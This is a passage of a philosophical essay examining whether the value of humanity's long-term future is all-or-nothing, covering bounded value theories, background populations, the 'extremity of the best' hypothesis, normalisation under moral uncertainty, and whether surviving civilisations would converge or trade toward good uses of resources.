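If the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, what we should do depends on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere or existed in the past. Suppose humanity can choose either one common-sense utopia for certain or a 10% chance of twenty, with extinction otherwise. If there is nobody else in the universe, the function above gives the certain utopia a value of 0.8 and the gamble about 0.1. Now suppose distant aliens already enjoy 1,000 utopias' worth of wellbeing. The universe is then so close to the ceiling that the curve is almost straight over the small range we can affect, which makes the gamble almost twice as good as the certain utopia. MacAskill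 and Assadi find it absurd that aliens or ancient societies should affect what it is best for us to do today.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020) studied this kind of dependence in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They call a theory of value additive if the value of a world is the sum of what each individual contributes to it. They prove that many non-additive theories come to agree with additive ones when there is a large enough "background population" that our choice does not affect.

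Average utilitarianism, on which the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing, is a simple example. Suppose that ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create a trillion new people, each with a wellbeing of 1.5. The average is higher if we help the existing people. But suppose there are also 10^15 beings elsewhere, each with a wellbeing of 1. Then helping the existing people raises the universal average by 0.00001, while creating the trillion raises it by about 0.0005, fifty times as much. With a large enough background population, an average utilitarian will approve of adding people whenever their wellbeing exceeds the background average.

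Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is much larger than the number of people alive now, since it includes everyone who has died and trillions of vertebrates. With a background population that large, Bostrom's argument from enormous numbers can persuade many people who deny that value adds up. But it also undermines the defense of Dichotomy that relies on a ceiling on value, because if value is in practice proportional to what humanity achieves, a utopia around one star is far less valuable than the best future.

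This result is limited because the background must be large relative to whatever we are comparing. Earth's animals greatly outnumber humans, but they are few compared with a population spread across 10^22 star systems. A bounded theory would be roughly linear at that scale only if there were far more life elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is very likely, because on leading cosmological theories the observable universe is a tiny fraction of the whole.

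A defender of the ceiling can apply it to only the *difference* that humanity makes, which is also how MacAskill and Assadi state Dichotomy. Value created by aliens then no longer counts toward the ceiling, but a new problem appears. Suppose aliens are equally likely to have created 0 or 10 units of wellbeing. A cautious plan adds 10 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20. A bold plan adds 21 units if aliens created 0 and none if they created 10, so the universe ends up with 21 or 10. The universe has better prospects under the bold plan, because both plans offer an even chance of 10, but the other outcome is 21 under the bold plan and 20 under the cautious one. Yet if the ceiling on our own contribution is low, a certain 10 counts for more than an even chance of 21, and we should choose the cautious plan. Decision theorists call this a violation of stochastic dominance,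 and it is a serious objection to a theory.

### No limit to badness

The ceiling is much less appealing for suffering. MacAskill and Assadi imagine Common-sense Infernotopia, a future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in agony. A decision-maker can let this happen, or can build a technology that might end civilisation painlessly before the agony begins but might instead lead to an infernotopia with ten times as many victims.

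If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, building the technology is better only when the chance of the painless end is above 90%. (The paper states this threshold backwards, as a chance below 10%.) Many people would want odds about that good. Making a hell ten times bigger does seem to make it many times worse, even though making a wonderful society ten times bigger may not make it close to ten times better.

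If badness has no limit, bad futures can have any value below zero, and there is no reason to expect their values to cluster. Making some of these futures less bad might then be the best thing anyone could do, but it counts for nothing under maxipok.

The expected value of survival also becomes doubtful. Suppose that common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, so that even the best possible future is worth about 1, and that one infernotopia is as bad as one utopia is good. An infernotopia around each of the 10^22 star systems that humanity could reach would be worth −10^22. If p is the probability of that outcome and every other future is perfect, the expected value of survival is about

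(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10^22,

which is negative whenever p is more than about one in 10^22. Less extreme outcomes have the same effect. A one in a billion chance that a billion star systems go this way is enough to cancel all the good, and a billion is only one in ten trillion of those within reach. On this theory extinction would be better than survival, which is the opposite of what maxipok assumes.

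One reply is that people who find life worse than death can end it. If future beings are free to do so, vast numbers of lives not worth living seem very unlikely, except perhaps where somebody deliberately creates suffering as a threat. This is a reason to expect less misery than in the thought experiment. But factory-farmed animals don't have this option, and owners might deny it to digital minds. The calculation also requires a probability below one in 10^22, which is far lower than "very unlikely" implies.

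It is more reasonable to conclude that the theory is flawed. People adopt a ceiling on value partly to stop tiny chances of enormous goods from deciding everything, but without a floor, tiny chances of enormous evils do so instead. Adding a floor also has absurd consequences. In a world already close to the floor, a vast amount of extra torture would make almost no difference to the total value, so Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it could be worth adding for the sake of a little happiness.

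It also matters whether the ceiling applies to goods and bads separately or to goods minus bads. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that humanity settles all 10^22 star systems and that suffering fills one of them. If a utopia around a single star gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and the theory treats bads the same way as goods, then suffering around a single star gets at least halfway to the floor. If the theory counts goods and bads separately, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5 or lower, so suffering in one system out of 10^22 brings the total below 0.5.

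Subtracting bads from goods first avoids this, since one star in 10^22 then makes no noticeable difference. But if a million galaxies of suffering exactly balanced several million galaxies of happiness, adding one utopia around one more star would raise the value of the whole from zero, the same as extinction, to 0.8.

MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) summarised the essay for an online forum in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). OscarD suggested there that the value of a world might be its average wellbeing multiplied by a function of its population that rises ever more slowly. One more happy galaxy would hardly change either number, so the sudden jump disappears. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a theory of this kind. MacAskill agreed that it avoids the jump, but thought it would still have to ignore the rest of the universe and would probably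 make early extinction look very good in expectation. OscarD accepted that these were important weaknesses.

### How much better the best could be

Dichotomy could also hold without a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is the physical system that generates the most pleasure per joule. According to *extremity of the best*, valorium is far better than almost anything else future people are likely to make. If so, a civilisation that fills its galaxies with valorium has an enormously good future, and any other use of them is worth almost nothing by comparison.

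This would vindicate maxipok, but in a form that few of its followers would recognise. A civilisation of free and happy people across a billion galaxies would count as an existential catastrophe, at least if we measure losses against the best attainable future. Preventing a pandemic would be valuable almost entirely because it preserved the chance of somebody later making valorium.

MacAskill and Assadi propose a thousandfold test for "far better". They take all the ways future civilisations might use resources, weight each by its likelihood, and exclude any that do no good or do harm. They then compare the average value per unit of resources in two groups. The top group contains uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best one. The ordinary group contains uses less than 90% as efficient as the level that only one use in a thousand exceeds. Extremity of the best is true if the ordinary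 group's average is less than a thousandth of the top group's.

Because the test relies on averages, a few fairly good uses can change the result. Suppose valorium produces 1,500 units of value and every other use produces 1. The hypothesis passes easily. But if one in a hundred of the other uses produces 100 units, their average rises to about 2, valorium is only about 750 times as good, and the hypothesis fails.

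The test is about *likely* uses of matter, so even if nearly every possible arrangement is worthless, the best likely use need not be vastly better than the rest. Almost no possible arrangement of metal, glass and rubber is a car that works, yet car factories reliably produce working cars. Future people will also choose what to make, and if they care about happiness or beauty, they will ignore almost all the worthless arrangements.

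A heavy-tailed distribution of value, in which extreme cases turn up fairly often, isn't enough either. Suppose that value per unit follows a log-normal distribution, which roughly describes personal wealth, and that physical limits cap it at the level one use in a thousand would otherwise exceed. If one standard deviation multiplies value by 2.7, the best uses are about 13 times as good as the average of the others, which is too little to pass the test. If it multiplies value by 20, they are a little over 200 times as good, which is still too little.

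### Evidence from human experience

Some people report experiences that seem to be in a different class from everything else in their lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky said that one could trade ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic attacks. If we take him literally and count a few seconds as five, the ratio is about 60 million to one. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote both men but think they were probably exaggerating.

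Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences. They asked 97 adults aged 21 to 64 to recall the two most intense pleasures and two most intense pains of their lives. Over half said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the second. They report that simulations of heavy-tailed experience matched the answers better than simulations in which the most intense feelings were at most ten times as strong as the mildest.

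The researchers call this a pilot study and say its support for their hypothesis is tentative. The sample is small, the answers rely on memory, and it isn't clear that people can say what "twice as intense" means. The hypothesis is also weaker than the one MacAskill and Assadi need. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy claim that our most intense pleasures or pains are at least 100 times as intense as our *mildest*. The thousandfold test compares the best with the *average* of the others, and includes experiences that no human has had.

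Research on perception gives some evidence to the contrary. Under a Weber-Fechner law, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each tenfold increase in the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. Brightness, loudness and weight roughly follow such laws, and there are signs that pleasant feelings do too. If they do, a stimulus a million times as strong would add only six equal steps of pleasure.

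But a law of this kind may hold within each type of experience and not between types. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that holding newborn twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby, but that holding one baby may be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream. The laws also describe how a fixed nervous system responds to a stronger stimulus, whereas a civilisation that wanted more pleasure could redesign the nervous system.

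People's choices are a third kind of evidence. MacAskill and Assadi report that in straw polls most people refuse a 50% risk of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, but they may refuse because they don't want to die. To avoid that problem, MacAskill and Assadi offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience, followed by a state no better than unconsciousness for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten good years seems to believe that the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as the best human one.

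They count this as evidence against extremity of the best, but it tests the hypothesis only indirectly. Someone could choose the ten good years and still think the best possible experience is far better than an ordinary hour. If it is 100 times as good as their best moments, and those are 20 times as good as an ordinary hour, then it is 2,000 times as good as the ordinary hour. We may also be bad at imagining joys that evolution gave us no reason to feel. An animal can die within minutes and lose any chance of reproducing, but nothing equally good for reproduction can happen so fast. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that this is why terrible pain is so much easier to produce in us than rapture, and that other beings might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

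None of this evidence measures the resources an experience requires, although the hypothesis is about value *per unit of resources*. Two equally happy minds might use very different amounts of energy. By Bostrom's estimates, a star could support 10^15 times as many people if their minds ran on computers, even if none of them was any happier. If future people are likely to keep biological bodies, digital minds could pass the thousandfold test for this reason alone. But if nearly everyone is likely to become digital anyway, ordinary uses of resources will have the same advantage and the gap will close.

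Other theories of wellbeing make the question even harder. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, we have no obvious way to find out whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about the hypothesis. They add that even if it is true, groups with different aims might divide the universe, and the universe's value would then depend on how much of it the makers of valorium controlled.

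### The case that near-best futures are a narrow target

Five months before that paper appeared, Moorhouse and MacAskill took a more definite view. They thought it likely that a few uses of resources would be much better than the rest, noting that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have heavy tails. Their main, broader claim was that very few surviving futures will achieve even half of what is possible unless people deliberately try to find out what is best and bring it about.

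They began with the present, in which rich societies have the means to end extreme poverty but have not, and farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery. Devout believers, environmentalists and socialists would list different problems, but nearly all of them see some enormous failing in the modern world.

Wealth and freedom would not remove every such failing. Future people might give digital minds too few rights or too many. They might fill space with blissful machines that have no friendships, knowledge or freedom, which would be wonderful if only pleasure matters but disastrous if those other things matter too. They might create too few people, or far too many whose lives are barely good. For most of these questions, no policy is safe on every reasonable moral view, and people who had chosen wrongly might be content with the result.

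Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many such factors, so that a very low score on one makes the whole value low. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average score of 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. Their simplest model has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth 1/2^5, or about 0.03, and only about one in 1,300 is worth more than 0.5.

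This is a problem for Dichotomy, because the model clusters most futures near zero, with a long, thin tail of higher values and no second peak. But its results depend on the factors being independent, and a society that reasons well about digital minds will probably reason well about population too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would be 1/6, more than five times as high as under independence, even though no factor would score higher on average. About one future in eight would be worth more than 0.5.

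Carl Shulman, who had sketched an argument much like Tarsney and Thomas's in a 2014 blog post, raised a different objection in the discussion of MacAskill and finm's summary. If the value of the future depends on many factors, fixing one will still leave most of them wrong. It might make the future ten times better, but only by raising its value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth. Shulman argued that far more is at stake in worlds where society tends to get things right unless some disaster, such as a whimsical permanent dictatorship, prevents it, so we should concentrate on averting the disaster.

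A made-up example shows when this works. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In the first, the future will go perfectly unless there is a catastrophe. In the second, its value is a product of independent factors. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 from the first possibility. Suppose we could instead make one factor perfect, doubling the average product. With 100 factors, the average is so small that doubling it gains almost nothing. With five, doubling it gains 0.5 × 0.031, or about 0.016, three times as much as cutting the risk.

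MacAskill replied that he agreed with Shulman if there are 100 factors, but not necessarily if there are five. He suggested working on worlds in which society has got every factor right but one, or on changes that would improve all the factors together. He also thought Shulman's argument was sound if success might be easy because future people will work out what is good and pursue it. But if success is easy because the correct moral theory has a low ceiling, we cannot assume that "the best" on that theory matters as much as it would on a theory with no ceiling.

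### Uncertainty between theories

We don't know whether value has a ceiling or how far the best uses of resources surpass the others, and MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty itself counts against Dichotomy. Suppose we give equal credence to a theory on which the future is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a theory on which it is equally likely to have any value in between. Averaging the two puts 40% of the probability between 0.1 and 0.9, where the first theory puts none.

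They admit that this is too quick. Suppose good futures are worth 1,000 on the two-peaked theory, while futures on the other theory are still worth between 0 and 1 on the same scale. The other theory then barely affects the average, which has two peaks again. The result therefore depends on how the stakes on one moral theory compare with the stakes on another, and philosophers disagree about how to make that comparison, or even whether it makes sense.

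One method, range normalisation, is to assume that the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same on every theory. Another, variance normalisation, is to assume that values are equally spread out on every theory, given agreed probabilities for the outcomes. To see how they differ, suppose that on a strict theory only the best 1% of futures are worth anything, while on a lenient one the best 50% are all equally good.

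| | Strict theory | Lenient theory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of futures with full value | 1% | 50% |
| Standard deviation before adjustment | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of the best future, range normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the best future, variance normalisation | 10 | 2 |

The last row is the original value of 1 divided by the standard deviation. Success is rare on the strict theory, so its values vary little. Rescaling both theories' values to the same spread therefore makes the best future count five times as much on the strict theory as on the lenient one.

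The choice of normalisation method can change what we should do. Suppose we give the theories equal credence, and can either raise the chance of one of the very best futures by one percentage point or raise the chance of an ordinary good future by three. Under range normalisation, the first option adds 0.01 to expected value and the second adds 0.015, because only the lenient theory gives the ordinary future any value. Under variance normalisation, the first adds 0.06 and the second 0.03.

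Moorhouse and MacAskill object to range normalisation because it makes the weight of a theory depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe we might affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Range normalisation requires the best possible future to stay equally valuable on every theory. It therefore implies that, in choices about something of fixed size, such as whether to save a village, anyone who learned this should have cut the weight of theories without a ceiling on value to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that learning the universe is big should lead us to ignore a theory on which size matters.

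They also compare two plans for the future. A cautious plan offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction. A risky plan offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the gap in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every theory, the cautious plan is much better, and the risky one is far worse than extinction. Under variance normalisation, the cautious plan is slightly better. A third method, which compares pairs of theories using outcomes they agree about, makes the risky plan much better.

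A ceiling on value could help rescue Dichotomy only if the best futures were worth more on the theory with the ceiling than on the theory without one. None of the methods that MacAskill and Assadi consider has that result. The best futures are worth the same under range normalisation, and they are worth less under variance normalisation if the theory with a ceiling allows bad futures to be much worse than good ones are good.

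Extremity of the best gives Dichotomy better support. If we use variance normalisation, or set the scale by an everyday difference such as the badness of stubbing a toe, the best futures are worth more if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The hypothesis could then dominate our calculations even if it is probably false, so Dichotomy might hold in expectation.

But the same reasoning favours more extreme hypotheses. Suppose an ordinary use of resources is worth 1, and each row is a hypothesis about how much better the best use is, with a tenth of the credence we give the row before.

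| How many times better the best use is | Credence | Contribution to the expected value of the best use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| 10 billion | 0.09% | 9 million |

The least likely hypothesis contributes almost all of the expected value, and we could add a fifth row with an even larger factor. Each row will contribute more than the one above unless our credence falls at least as fast as the factors rise. MacAskill and Assadi don't think anyone knows enough to justify being a hundred times more confident in a factor of 1,000 than in a factor of 100,000, so the expected value of the best use has no finite limit, as in the St Petersburg game. They conclude that these methods give too much weight to theories with extreme upsides.

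A defender could argue that physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can power, so if value depends on computation, the table must end somewhere. But physics doesn't limit how much better one arrangement of matter can be than another under a moral theory, and the table could go on for a very long way before reaching any limit.

We might refuse to compare stakes between theories. We could then no longer use Extremity of the best to defend Dichotomy in the face of our uncertainty. But MacAskill and Assadi would also lose their simple argument, because averaging a two-peaked distribution with a spread-out one assumes that a value of 1 means the same on both theories.

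## Would surviving civilisations use their resources well?

Even if near-best futures are a narrow target, future people may hit it if they find out what is best and try to bring it about. Bostrom had something like this in mind when he told Beckstead that many civilisations, once good enough, would approach the best possible course over time.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve about 90% of it. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough while others fly past. If so, surviving civilisations would end up near the maximum possible value or near zero, as Dichotomy requires.

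Maxipok would also hold if civilisations converged on a mediocre society. Suppose cultural competition pushed every surviving civilisation into the same arrangement, worth 2% of the best possible one. The only way to improve the future would then be to make survival more likely. But raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add only 0.02% of the best possible value, and Bostrom might have to call the arrangement a flawed realisation, which is a kind of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's idea is more interesting if civilisations converge on something good.

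### Knowing more and repairing mistakes

Beckstead accepted that later people can usually repair our mistakes because they will know more than we do. Much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legal euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences, and better evidence could bring them to agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse add that advanced AI will probably reason about ethics better than any human. Bostrom once compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, meaning that they can barely do philosophy at all.

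History gives some encouragement. Over the past few centuries most countries have abolished slavery and given women more rights, and even dictatorships now usually claim to be democracies. If education and reflection drove these changes, more of both should bring further progress.

Beckstead also warned that later generations may not see a problem. In a simple model where each generation repairs a tenth of the remaining damage from its ancestors' mistakes, only about 0.5% of the original damage is left after 50 generations. But if 30% of the original damage comes from mistakes that nobody regards as mistakes, nobody tries to repair that part, and the total stays above 30% of its original level however long civilisation lasts.

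MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to expect mistakes of this kind. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day cannot protest, strike or win people over, as the victims of slavery and discrimination could. Companies might design digital minds that never complain, and people who never exist cannot object to their absence. We should also be careful about treating the past as a record of progress, because the history that produced modern values also produced the standards by which we judge them. A total utilitarian might think that the trend to smaller families has done enormous harm. If American women had kept having at least four children each, more than a billion people might now live in the United States.

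Present agreement may also break down once people are very wealthy. Health and money help people pursue almost any aim, so people who disagree about what ultimately matters can agree to provide more of them. Once everyone has plenty, they must decide what to use it for. Someone who values only pleasure may want a life of unbroken bliss, while someone who values the satisfaction of preferences may object that such a life contains hardly any preferences to satisfy. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Moral views may likewise diverge as people reflect further, and humanity has done very little moral reflection so far.

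People also have practical reasons to agree with their neighbours. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A group with a galaxy to itself would face no such pressure.

### Rulers who do not care and people who will not listen

Even if future people could work out what is best, those in power might not want to act on it. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator who rules everyone forever. The future under this dictator could fall almost anywhere between the worst and best possible, depending on what the dictator wants. The regime has no competitors, so competition would not push it towards any particular form.

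According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay thought that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of ending well, because the dictator would discover what is valuable and come to want it. But a dictator might discover what is valuable and not care. And if learning what is valuable does change people's motives, a dictator who likes his present plans has a reason to avoid learning it. He could ban certain arguments from his palace, or set up machines to carry out his plans even if he later changed his mind.

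Ordinary people do this in milder ways. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after many years of ethical reflection you would want to give the money to strangers instead. You would probably still buy the present. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook. They ask these advisers how to carry out their policies, but seldom ask whether their own values are wrong. People with superintelligent advisers might do the same.

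Some people would remain unmoved by arguments that they would accept after a million years of thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare persuading them to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

These cases show that survivors need more than time and intelligence to reach the best future, and the strong form of Dichotomy requires almost all good enough civilisations to reach it. The cases don't show that most surviving civilisations will go badly, and a dictator could be wise.

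### What very rich people would do with their money

Another argument for convergence needs only a little goodwill. It assumes that people's preferences have the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. The function f flattens out, because a second house adds less to your life than the first. The function g is roughly a straight line, because saving 2,000 lives is about twice as good as saving 1,000. Economists call preferences of this form quasilinear.

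Suppose a woman's utility is ln x + y/10,000,000, where x is the number of dollars she spends on herself and y is the number she spends on moral aims. Another dollar on herself adds about 1/x, while a dollar on moral aims always adds one ten-millionth, so she spends her first $10 million on herself and everything after that on moral aims. She would therefore give nothing if she had $1 million and 99.9% of her money if she had $10 billion.

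If she were a thousand times less altruistic, she would keep the first $10 billion, but with $10 trillion she would again give away 99.9%. If future people are millions or billions of times richer than we are, even a weak desire to do good could lead them to spend nearly all their money on it.

The result depends on the shape of g. If the woman's utility were instead ln x + 0.1 ln y, she would give about 9% of her money however rich she became. Billionaires' giving so far looks more like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return yields $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The evidence is weak, since some of them may plan to give later and all of them are far less rich than someone who owned a galaxy would be, but it does not suggest that wealth alone makes people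 altruistic.

Selfish wants may never be satisfied, either. Someone might want to live as long as possible, and think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000. Someone else might collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. A person with even one want like these will always have a selfish alternative to spending the next dollar on moral causes. If each extra galaxy gives a collector 1.1 units of satisfaction when he keeps it and 1 unit when he gives it to a good cause, he will keep them all, even though he cares about morality almost as much as about his collection.

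Rivalry can have the same effect even if each person's appetite is limited. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of wanting to be the richest person alive. Whoever achieves this needs no more wealth, but if many people want it, no amount will satisfy them all.

The argument also leaves open which moral aims people will have. Someone who cares only about a god's glory might sincerely and selflessly build temples across a million star systems. If the god doesn't exist, nearly all of that effort may be wasted. The two-part function is good evidence that people with vast wealth will spend most of it on wants that never reach diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence that those wants will be good.

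### Whether altruists would gain influence over time

Altruists may come to control more of the future even if they are rare today. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, distinguished two stories people tell about a good future. Either self-interested people bargain and make a world that is good to live in, or altruists use their influence to make it good. He thought evolution need not favour selfishness, because anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has a motive to survive and acquire resources.

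Patience might help altruists in particular, because people who want to help others at any time in the future have less reason to spend now. Suppose patient altruists start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. They would own about 6% after one century and about 76% after three centuries.

Three centuries may be too long, though, if people divide up space or write a permanent constitution before then. Patient people can also be selfish or fanatical, so the ones who win may not be altruists. Altruism can also be a disadvantage. In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that someone who builds a useful bridge or finds a useful invention may help civilisation while reducing their own relative success at reproducing. Values that lead people to make such sacrifices will then have less and less influence.

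*Should we expect the future to be good* replies directly to Christiano's argument, which it sets out as three premises. It gives reasons to doubt both that people with our values would gain disproportionate influence and that they would make the future go well if they did. It concludes that we have no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good.

Self-interest is a more hopeful motive than it may sound. Trade has made the world far richer, though hardly anyone set out to do that. If the best futures contained only the people who already exist, living the lives that are best for them, self-interest might take us most of the way to them. But self-interest gives people no reason to create additional happy people, and may give them a reason to create digital servants with miserable lives. Some of the best experiences might also be so alien that nobody now alive could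 have them and remain the same person.

### Pooling moral evidence

Some people want to help the poor or protect forests, and would still want this whatever they learned about ethics. Others want to do whatever is right, and would change their plans if they found they were mistaken. Philosophers call this wanting to do good *de dicto*. People with this motive have a reason to listen to each other, since anyone who disagrees with them may have noticed something they missed.

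Suppose two such people start out thinking theories A and B are equally likely. One finds evidence that favours A by four to one, and the other finds separate evidence that favours B by two to one. Before they talk, the first gives A a probability of 80% and the second gives it 33%. Their combined evidence favours A by two to one, so once they share it, both should give A 67%. Theorems about rational agreement extend this to people who share only their conclusions.

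If most powerful people in the future reasoned this way, they might come to have similar aims, and surviving futures would then resemble each other. This would support the case for maxipok even if the shared aims were somewhat mistaken, because there would still be little variation among surviving futures for anyone to influence.

But the two people reach the same answer only because they started with the same probabilities. Suppose one had started out favouring A by nine to one and the other favouring B by nine to one. After pooling the same evidence, the first would give A a probability of 95% and the second would give it 18%. In science, enough new evidence usually overwhelms such differences. In ethics it may not, because people also disagree about what counts as evidence. For example, some people treat a strong intuition against torture as data, while others treat it as a bias left by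 evolution.

People who want particular things will not converge. Two people who each want to honour their own god can agree on every fact about history and physics and still build different temples. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would be confused by, or not attracted to, the idea of doing whatever is right, apart from the particular things they care about.

### Why moral realism does not guarantee convergence

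Moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks or wants, may seem to settle the question in Bostrom's favour. Mathematicians in different countries prove the same theorems, and if ethics is similar, advanced civilisations should discover the same moral truths.

Surviving civilisations might discover the moral truth and do nothing about it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If externalists are right, everyone could agree on the moral truth and carry on as before. Internalists think that believing an act is wrong always gives you some motivation to avoid it. In that case, anyone who values their present way of life has a reason to avoid finding out the moral truth. A dictator might ban arguments from his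 palace for this reason.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if there are moral facts, they are likely to strike most people as strange. Facts that do not depend on our wishes could easily require something nobody wants to do. So if moral realism is true, people are more likely to come to share correct moral beliefs, but less likely to want to act on them.

For a civilisation to use its resources well on this route, its rulers must discover the truth, accept it, care about it enough and still have the power to act on it. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all four is 41%.

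Convergence is even harder if there are no moral facts. On a simple subjectivist view, a good future is one that fits your own preferences, perhaps as they would be after careful reflection. But people start with different preferences and may reflect on them differently. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. They conclude that shared human nature is not specific enough to make people converge. If people do converge, it is probably because something about the moral truth or experience itself would also lead aliens and AI systems to the same views.

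Even if moral realism is true, rulers may ignore the moral facts or avoid learning them. MacAskill and Assadi give this reply to a possible defence of Dichotomy, the argument that nothing matters very much without moral facts, so we should plan as if realism were true. It is hard to know how to assess the claim about what matters, but their reply doesn't depend on it.

### Trade between value systems

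People can get most of what they want without agreeing. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

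MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise between groups with different values is the most likely route to a near-best future. Suppose most people want only a pleasant common-sense utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion or so galaxies to the minority, and each group would have almost everything it wanted. Or suppose some people value bliss and others value wisdom. Splitting the resources equally would give each group 50% of its ideal, but using them to create beings who are both blissful and wise might give each group 90%.

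Trade works less well between groups whose wants are very specific and can never be fully satisfied. If two groups each want to fill every galaxy with their own kind of mind, and the two kinds have nothing in common, neither can give up a galaxy without losing what it could have done there. Groups that look similar may have the least to offer each other. For example, people who worship rival gods agree that worship is what matters, but no single temple would satisfy both groups. An environmentalist could probably make a deal with either group.

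It then matters how much the people with the best values own before they start to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be roughly ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the right kind, then so would be about one in a hundred of the people competing for distant galaxies.

The timing of a bargain matters too. The two-part utility function implies that people who are not yet very rich care mostly about their own comfort. A bargain made now could give them permanent comfort using few resources and leave the distant galaxies to people with larger aims. If they waited until they were vastly rich, they would want galaxies as well.

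Threats could wipe out the gains from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture animals unless he gives her what she wants. Some threateners may carry out their threats, and on many moral views bads count for more than goods. If executed threats took up 5% of all resources, and each unit spent on suffering did 20 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness did good, the harm would cancel out the good done with the other 95%. Trade can also fail if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the best values, or if a majority bans something that only a minority wants.

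These arguments made MacAskill more optimistic, but not enough to support Bostrom's view. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after coming across some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to 5–10% after further analysis. These figures are judgements, not model outputs, but if they are even roughly right, a typical future in which humanity survives would be far worse than the best one.

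### Dividing resources between groups

If trade does not bring the different groups' aims together, each may use its own share as it likes. Many societies could control star systems, with some using them superbly and others wasting them. MacAskill and Assadi regard this as one of the two most general objections to Dichotomy. Even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the others, the future could achieve anywhere from almost none to almost all of its possible value, depending on how much the best users hold. The same is true if each person spends part of their wealth on themselves, part on good causes and part on misguided ones.

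Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival, that the groups who make the best use of resources will hold 30% of them, and that everyone else's uses are worth a thousandth as much. If the best possible future is worth 1, the expected value of the future is

0.9 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.001) ≈ 0.27.

Giving the best users one more percentage point of the resources adds 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.009, to expected value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.3007, or about 0.003. The extra point of resources is worth about three times as much, though nobody would call it an existential catastrophe if the best users held 30% instead of 31%.

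The result depends on how much the best users would hold anyway.

| Share held by the best users | Gain from one more point of share | Gain from one more point of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% | 0.009 | 0.009 |

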